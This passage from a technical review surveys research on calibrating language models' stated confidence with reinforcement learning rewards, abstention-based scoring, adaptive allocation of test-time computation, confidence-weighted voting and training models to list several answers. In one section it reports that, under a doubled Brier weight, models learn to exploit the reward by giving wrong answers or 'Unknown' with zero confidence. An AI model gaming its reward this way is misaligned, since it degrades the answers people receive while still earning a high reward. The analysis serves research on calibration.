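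The researchers read the responses and found that the model often worked out the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. When they added an instruction not to write arbitrary numbers for questions unrelated to mathematics, accuracy rose to 49.8% and ECE rose slightly, to 0.21. Most of the loss came from this formatting error, though accuracy stayed a little below the 50.9% of RLCR without the warm-up.

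### An independent test of the weight

Tan, Lin and colleagues in Singapore have since tested the theory on other data. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several rewards, including RLCR's and a version that doubled the Brier weight. The table gives accuracy by difficulty. The HotpotQA questions had two paragraphs removed at random, so some lacked necessary evidence. DeepMath is another set of mathematics problems.

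| Questions | Correctness only | Brier weight 1 (RLCR) | Brier weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Big-Math, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Big-Math, medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% |
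| Big-Math, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |

On HotpotQA, doubling the weight reduced accuracy proportionally most on hard questions, by 54%, compared with 16% on easy ones. In percentage points, medium questions lost the most. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since with a weight of 2, a deliberately wrong answer earns the highest reward when the model is less than 50% likely to be right. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. RLCR's original weight didn't cause this collapse, though it scored one to two points below correctness-only training on DeepMath.

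The results on the other two datasets are harder to explain. With the doubled weight, accuracy on DeepMath collapsed even on easy questions, while accuracy on Big-Math barely changed, even on hard questions that the model usually got wrong. The theory identifies which rewards a model can exploit, but it can't yet predict when a model will learn to exploit them during training. Tan and colleagues leave that question to future work. The log-score failure also occurs outside toy tasks. When the log score was added to the correctness reward, accuracy fell to 2% on hard HotpotQA questions and to almost zero on DeepMath.

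### Paying models to abstain

Most tests that developers use to compare models also reward guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They propose stating the scoring rule in each question. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

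They tried this on four leading models with a simple safeguard, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at a penalty of 3, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

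This proposal is closely related to RLCR. Suppose a model takes such a test at every confidence threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors, and answers only when $t$ is below its stated confidence $q$. Averaging the scores with weight $2(1-t)$ gives $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove a general version of this link. Kalai and colleagues fix the threshold in the question, while a model trained with RLCR states its confidence and lets users choose how much risk to accept.

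Training with a single threshold teaches a model less about confidence. Damani and colleagues tried a reward that gave 0.5 for abstaining, and expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only to 0.31. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they measured confidence by forbidding the model to abstain and asking it for a confidence score, which it had not been trained to give.

### Separating the two rewards

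Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a more direct challenge in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, arguing that rewarding accuracy and calibration together makes them interfere. An overconfident model's more confident responses also tend to be more accurate. Training that lowers average confidence makes those responses rarer, which can lower accuracy. Their argument doesn't contradict the RLCR theorem, which concerns the best final policy rather than the direction of a training step.

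Their method, DCPO, applies a correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward only to the stated confidence. The calibration reward is the negative of the gap between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers in its group.

On five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy, RLVR 60.4% and RLCR 56.5%. RLCR lost the most accuracy on difficult competition problems, as one might expect, since it gives little reward for correct answers at low confidence. Prompting explains part of the overall gap, because RLVR's accuracy fell to 57.4% when the researchers also asked it to state its confidence. But DCPO also stated its confidence without losing accuracy, so the claim that RLCR preserves accuracy looks weaker on hard mathematics than on HotpotQA.

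Damani and colleagues had tried a related separation, applying the Brier score only to the analysis and confidence of a model that had finished RLVR. Accuracy held up, but calibration was worse than with RLCR, with an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA compared with 0.03. They suggest that learning both skills together may help, or that a finished RLVR model is a poor starting point. DCPO trains both from the start, so their experiment doesn't settle whether its separation works.

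DCPO also lacks RLCR's theoretical guarantee because its calibration reward is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. If the target were only whether the answer was right, a model with a 60% chance of being right would have an average gap between confidence and target of 0.48 if it stated 60% confidence and 0.40 if it stated 100%. The reward would therefore favor overconfidence. DCPO reduces this distortion by blending the group's success rate into the target, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments its ECE was slightly lower than RLCR's, at 0.128 against 0.139.

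## Using estimates of success to spend computation and give several answers

An RLCR model outputs an estimate of its chance of being right after reasoning about a question. In earlier work, *Learning How Hard to Think* (2025), Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate predictor to estimate that chance before the model wrote anything, and used the estimate to decide how much computation each question should get. Damani's MIT thesis, *Input Adaptive Allocation of Language Model Computation* (2025), has the same abstract as that paper.

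### Deciding how many answers to sample

One common way to use more computation is best-of-k, in which a model writes k answers and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest. Developers usually use the same k for every question. This wastes samples on questions the model gets right the first time and on questions it will almost never get right.

Suppose a perfect checker finds a right answer whenever the samples include one, and each sample has a chance $p$ of being right. The $k$-th sample helps only if it is right and all the earlier ones were wrong, so it adds

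$$p(1-p)^{k-1}$$

to the chance of success. The table shows this gain for an easy, a middling and a nearly hopeless question.

| Chance per sample | 1st sample adds | 2nd adds | 3rd adds | 7th adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Dividing nine samples equally among the three questions produces 1.69 right answers on average. Giving two to the easy question, seven to the middling one and none to the hopeless one produces 1.91. The algorithm finds this division by repeatedly giving the next sample to the question that gains most from it. This method is optimal when each extra sample on a question adds less than the one before. A question that gets no samples receives a default reply such as "I don't know".

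Since $p$ isn't known in advance, the predictor has to estimate it. For mathematics, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each of 15,000 training problems, recorded the share that were correct, and trained the predictor to estimate that share from the question alone. In one version, the predictor is a small network that takes the language model's internal representation of the question as input, which the model computes anyway before writing an answer. In another, it is the language model itself, fine-tuned with a small set of extra parameters. For chat, where answers are not simply right or wrong, the predictor learned to estimate how much reward each additional sample would add.

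If questions arrive in a batch, the algorithm can compare them directly. To handle them one at a time, the researchers grouped a separate set of questions by predicted difficulty and worked out the best number of samples for each group. A new question gets its group's number of samples, and computation use meets the budget only on average.

The main baseline gave every question the same number of samples.

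| Task | Language model | Result against equal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathstral-7B | Same success rate with 25–50% less computation at budgets of eight or more samples per question; small gains below that |
| Programming | StarCoder-15B | Clear gains below eight samples per question; mixed above |
| Chat | Gemma | Same reward with 0–10% less computation |
| Chat, only questions with very high or very low variation in reward | Gemma | Same reward with 25–40% less computation |

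The saving of "up to 50%" is a best case. In ordinary chat, even an allocator given the true gains from extra samples would have saved only 15–25%, because a few samples were usually enough.

Small prediction errors hurt performance in programming, where the model had no chance on half of the problems, compared with 5% in mathematics. If the predictor gives an impossible problem a 1% chance, each further sample on it seems to add almost 0.01, however many have failed. In the example above, that looks better than an eleventh sample on the middling question, which adds 0.008. At high budgets, the batch method did worse than equal sampling. The grouped method always did better than equal sampling, because it put impossible and nearly impossible problems together and gave them all the same budget.

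The mathematics results also depend on a checker that knew the reference answer, so they show how often the samples included a right answer. A real system would still have to pick that answer out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much the choice of scorer matters. For each of 100 problems, they took three programs from each of five low-cost models and changed only the rule for choosing among the three. Running the programs on the public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while asking the same model to judge gave 376. Most of that gap came from cases where the judge returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions.

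### Choosing between a cheap and a costly procedure

The same idea works for routing, which sends each question to one of two procedures, one of which uses more computation. The predictor estimates the chance that a reward model would score the more intensive procedure's answer higher. If there is enough computation to run that procedure on 60% of questions, the router picks the 60% with the highest estimates.

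Damani and colleagues tried this with two sizes of Gemma, and with a Llama model with and without a guided search that took ten times as much computation. In both cases, routing matched the average reward of the procedure that used more computation while using it on only 50–75% of questions, and did better than choosing those questions at random. At some budgets, routing beat using that procedure every time, because the other procedure sometimes gave a better answer.

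The routing predictors were fairly weak, however. They closed about a third of the gap between the loss from always guessing the average and the best achievable loss, while the predictors for mathematics and programming closed 60% and 66%. The same reward model supplied both the training targets and the final scores, so these experiments don't show whether people would have liked the routed answers as much.

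The predictors generalized to some new data. One trained on a collection of mathematics problems, with all problems from the MATH benchmark removed, did about as well on MATH as one trained on MATH itself.

### Adaptive reasoning in 2025 and 2026

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small models released in 2023 and 2024, before long reasoning became standard. Developers now also have to decide how long a model should reason before it answers.

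OpenAI first did this with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model and learned partly from users switching between them, according to its *GPT‑5 system card*. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, who got the fast model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Developers have also trained models to adjust their own reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), GPT-5.1 answered a simple request with about 50 tokens, compared with about 250 for GPT-5. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude decides for each request whether and how long to reason, within an effort level that the developer can set.

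Researchers have continued to work on both approaches. Sonata, which Li, Hou and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Thinking*, is the closest to Damani's predictor. It uses the model's internal representation of a question to predict how much separate attempts to answer it would agree, and allots more reasoning when predicted agreement is low. Sonata cut reasoning tokens by 20–60% at the same accuracy. *When2Think* (2026) instead trains the model to choose whether to reason. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of responses with reasoning rose from about 20% on the easiest problems to over 70% on the hardest.

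A different MIT team adjusts the amount of computation while the model is solving the problem, as MIT News reported in *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems*. A second model scores partial solutions, and the system explores fewer paths when success looks likely. Existing scorers overestimated the chance of success, which would have made the system cut computation too soon, so the team first recalibrated them. The method used as little as half the computation of existing methods at similar accuracy.

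Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, also divide a shared budget among questions. They give a question more samples only if the expected gain in accuracy per extra sample exceeds a threshold, and adjust the threshold until the average number of samples fits the budget. *Learning How Hard to Think* had already formalised the problem as constrained optimisation, though Zhai, Li and colleagues describe themselves as the first to do so.

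Their headline relative gain of 12.8% on mathematics is also generous, because it compares 55.4% accuracy at 2.58 samples per question with 49.1% for equal sampling at 2. The gain is about 8% over random allocation, which reached 51.5% with 2.98 samples.

Models that manage their own reasoning on single questions can still be poor at dividing a budget among several. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams with visible point values and one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked in the order the questions appeared and used fewer tokens on later ones. In exams of 20 questions, effort had a correlation of −0.48 with position and only 0.11 with point value. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the most valuable questions. A separate allocator like Damani's may therefore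 still be useful for shared budgets, though the experiment did not include the strongest commercial models.

### Voting with stated confidence

With RLCR, the model states its own confidence after reasoning, so no separate predictor is needed. In the RLCR paper, Damani and colleagues tested whether the stated confidence could help choose among several answers to one question. They used confidence-weighted voting, in which each answer counts in proportion to its confidence.

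Suppose three samples answer "Paris" with confidences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and two answer "Lyon" with 0.6 and 0.5. Paris wins a plain vote by three to two, but Lyon wins by 1.1 to 0.7 when each vote is weighted by its confidence.

The researchers used the HotpotQA-trained model and averaged accuracy over seven datasets, six of which it wasn't trained on. Weighted voting was more accurate than plain voting and than taking the single most confident answer. It was also more accurate than two methods that used the probability the model assigned to its own text, and it needed no reward model or extra training. The paper plots these gains as averages, so weighting may not help on every dataset.

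The team also tried sampling several analyses of one fixed answer and averaging the resulting confidences. This improved the Brier score only modestly, because the model usually gave nearly the same confidence each time.

Confidences in rival answers were less consistent, since they tended to add up to more than 1 on unfamiliar datasets. For example, a model might give one answer a confidence of 0.7 in some samples and a competing answer 0.6 in others.

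This does not necessarily change the result of the vote, since inflating every confidence by the same factor leaves the same answer in first place. It matters more to a person who sees only one of those answers and trusts its stated confidence.

### Training a model to give several answers

Sampling an RLVR model repeatedly often produces the same answer, a loss of variety like the one seen under RLHF. In March 2026, a team led by Isha Puri that included Damani proposed training the model to reason once and list several different answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward the whole set. If the model lists $K$ answers and $c_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, the reward is

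$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i.$$

The model earns one point for each right answer and nothing at all if any answer is repeated. With $K = 1$ this is ordinary RLVR. A second version asks for a confidence $q_i$ in each answer and subtracts the average Brier score:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2.$$

With $K = 1$, this is RLCR. With three answers, each Brier score has a weight of one third. The model therefore can't gain by listing a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0, but calibration also has less weight than in RLCR.

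The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks:

- medical cases, most with several acceptable diagnoses
- HotpotQA questions with one or both useful paragraphs removed
- short Python programming problems

They compared one response containing three answers with three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. For the separate responses, "first answer" in the table means one chosen at random.

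| Task | Training | Right answers per set | First-answer accuracy | Tokens per set | First-answer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | RLVR, one answer | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 | 0.34 |
| Diagnosis | RLVR, three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 | 0.16 |
| Diagnosis | RLCR, one answer | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1,378 | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis | RLCR, three answers | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR, one answer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 | 0.48 |
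| HotpotQA | RLVR, three answers | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR, one answer | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1,782 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR, three answers | 0.27 | 0.19 | 622 | 0.31 |
| Coding | RLVR, one answer | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 | 0.56 |
| Coding | RLVR, three answers | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 | 0.54 |
| Coding | RLCR, one answer | 0.89 | 0.27 | 518 | 0.53 |
| Coding | RLCR, three answers | 1.38 | 0.48 | 251 | 0.37 |

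Coding improved most. First-answer accuracy under RLVR rose from 0.29 to 0.49, with less than half the tokens. But the baseline was weak, since the untrained model scored 0.34 when simply asked for three answers. The programs may also be less varied than they look, because two programs count as distinct if their code structure differs at all. In one example from the paper, two of the three programs use the same method, except that one stores an intermediate result first.

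In diagnosis, the model found more of the acceptable answers, but its first answer was right less often. That helps someone who wants a list of possibilities to investigate, but not someone who reads only the first answer. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put its best one first. Asking the one-answer RLVR model for three diagnoses also lowered its first-answer accuracy, to 0.42, so the drop may come from listing answers rather than from the new training.

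The size of the gain in diagnosis is hard to interpret because the paper defines the measure inconsistently. Its formula gives the share of answers that are right, but the coding figures exceed 1, so they must be counts.

Calibration was mixed. On HotpotQA, the first answer from the three-answer RLCR model had an ECE of 0.31, much worse than ordinary RLCR's 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the set contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. They had penalised totals above 1, but the model did not learn to keep its totals far enough below 1.

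The same habit is wrong for a different reason in a medical example, where more than one diagnosis was correct. The model gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20, which add up to 1, as if only one could be correct. The reference list included both pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism.

Using fewer tokens also doesn't always shorten the wait. Three separate diagnosis responses averaged about 400 tokens each and could run in parallel, while the combined response took 677 tokens in sequence.
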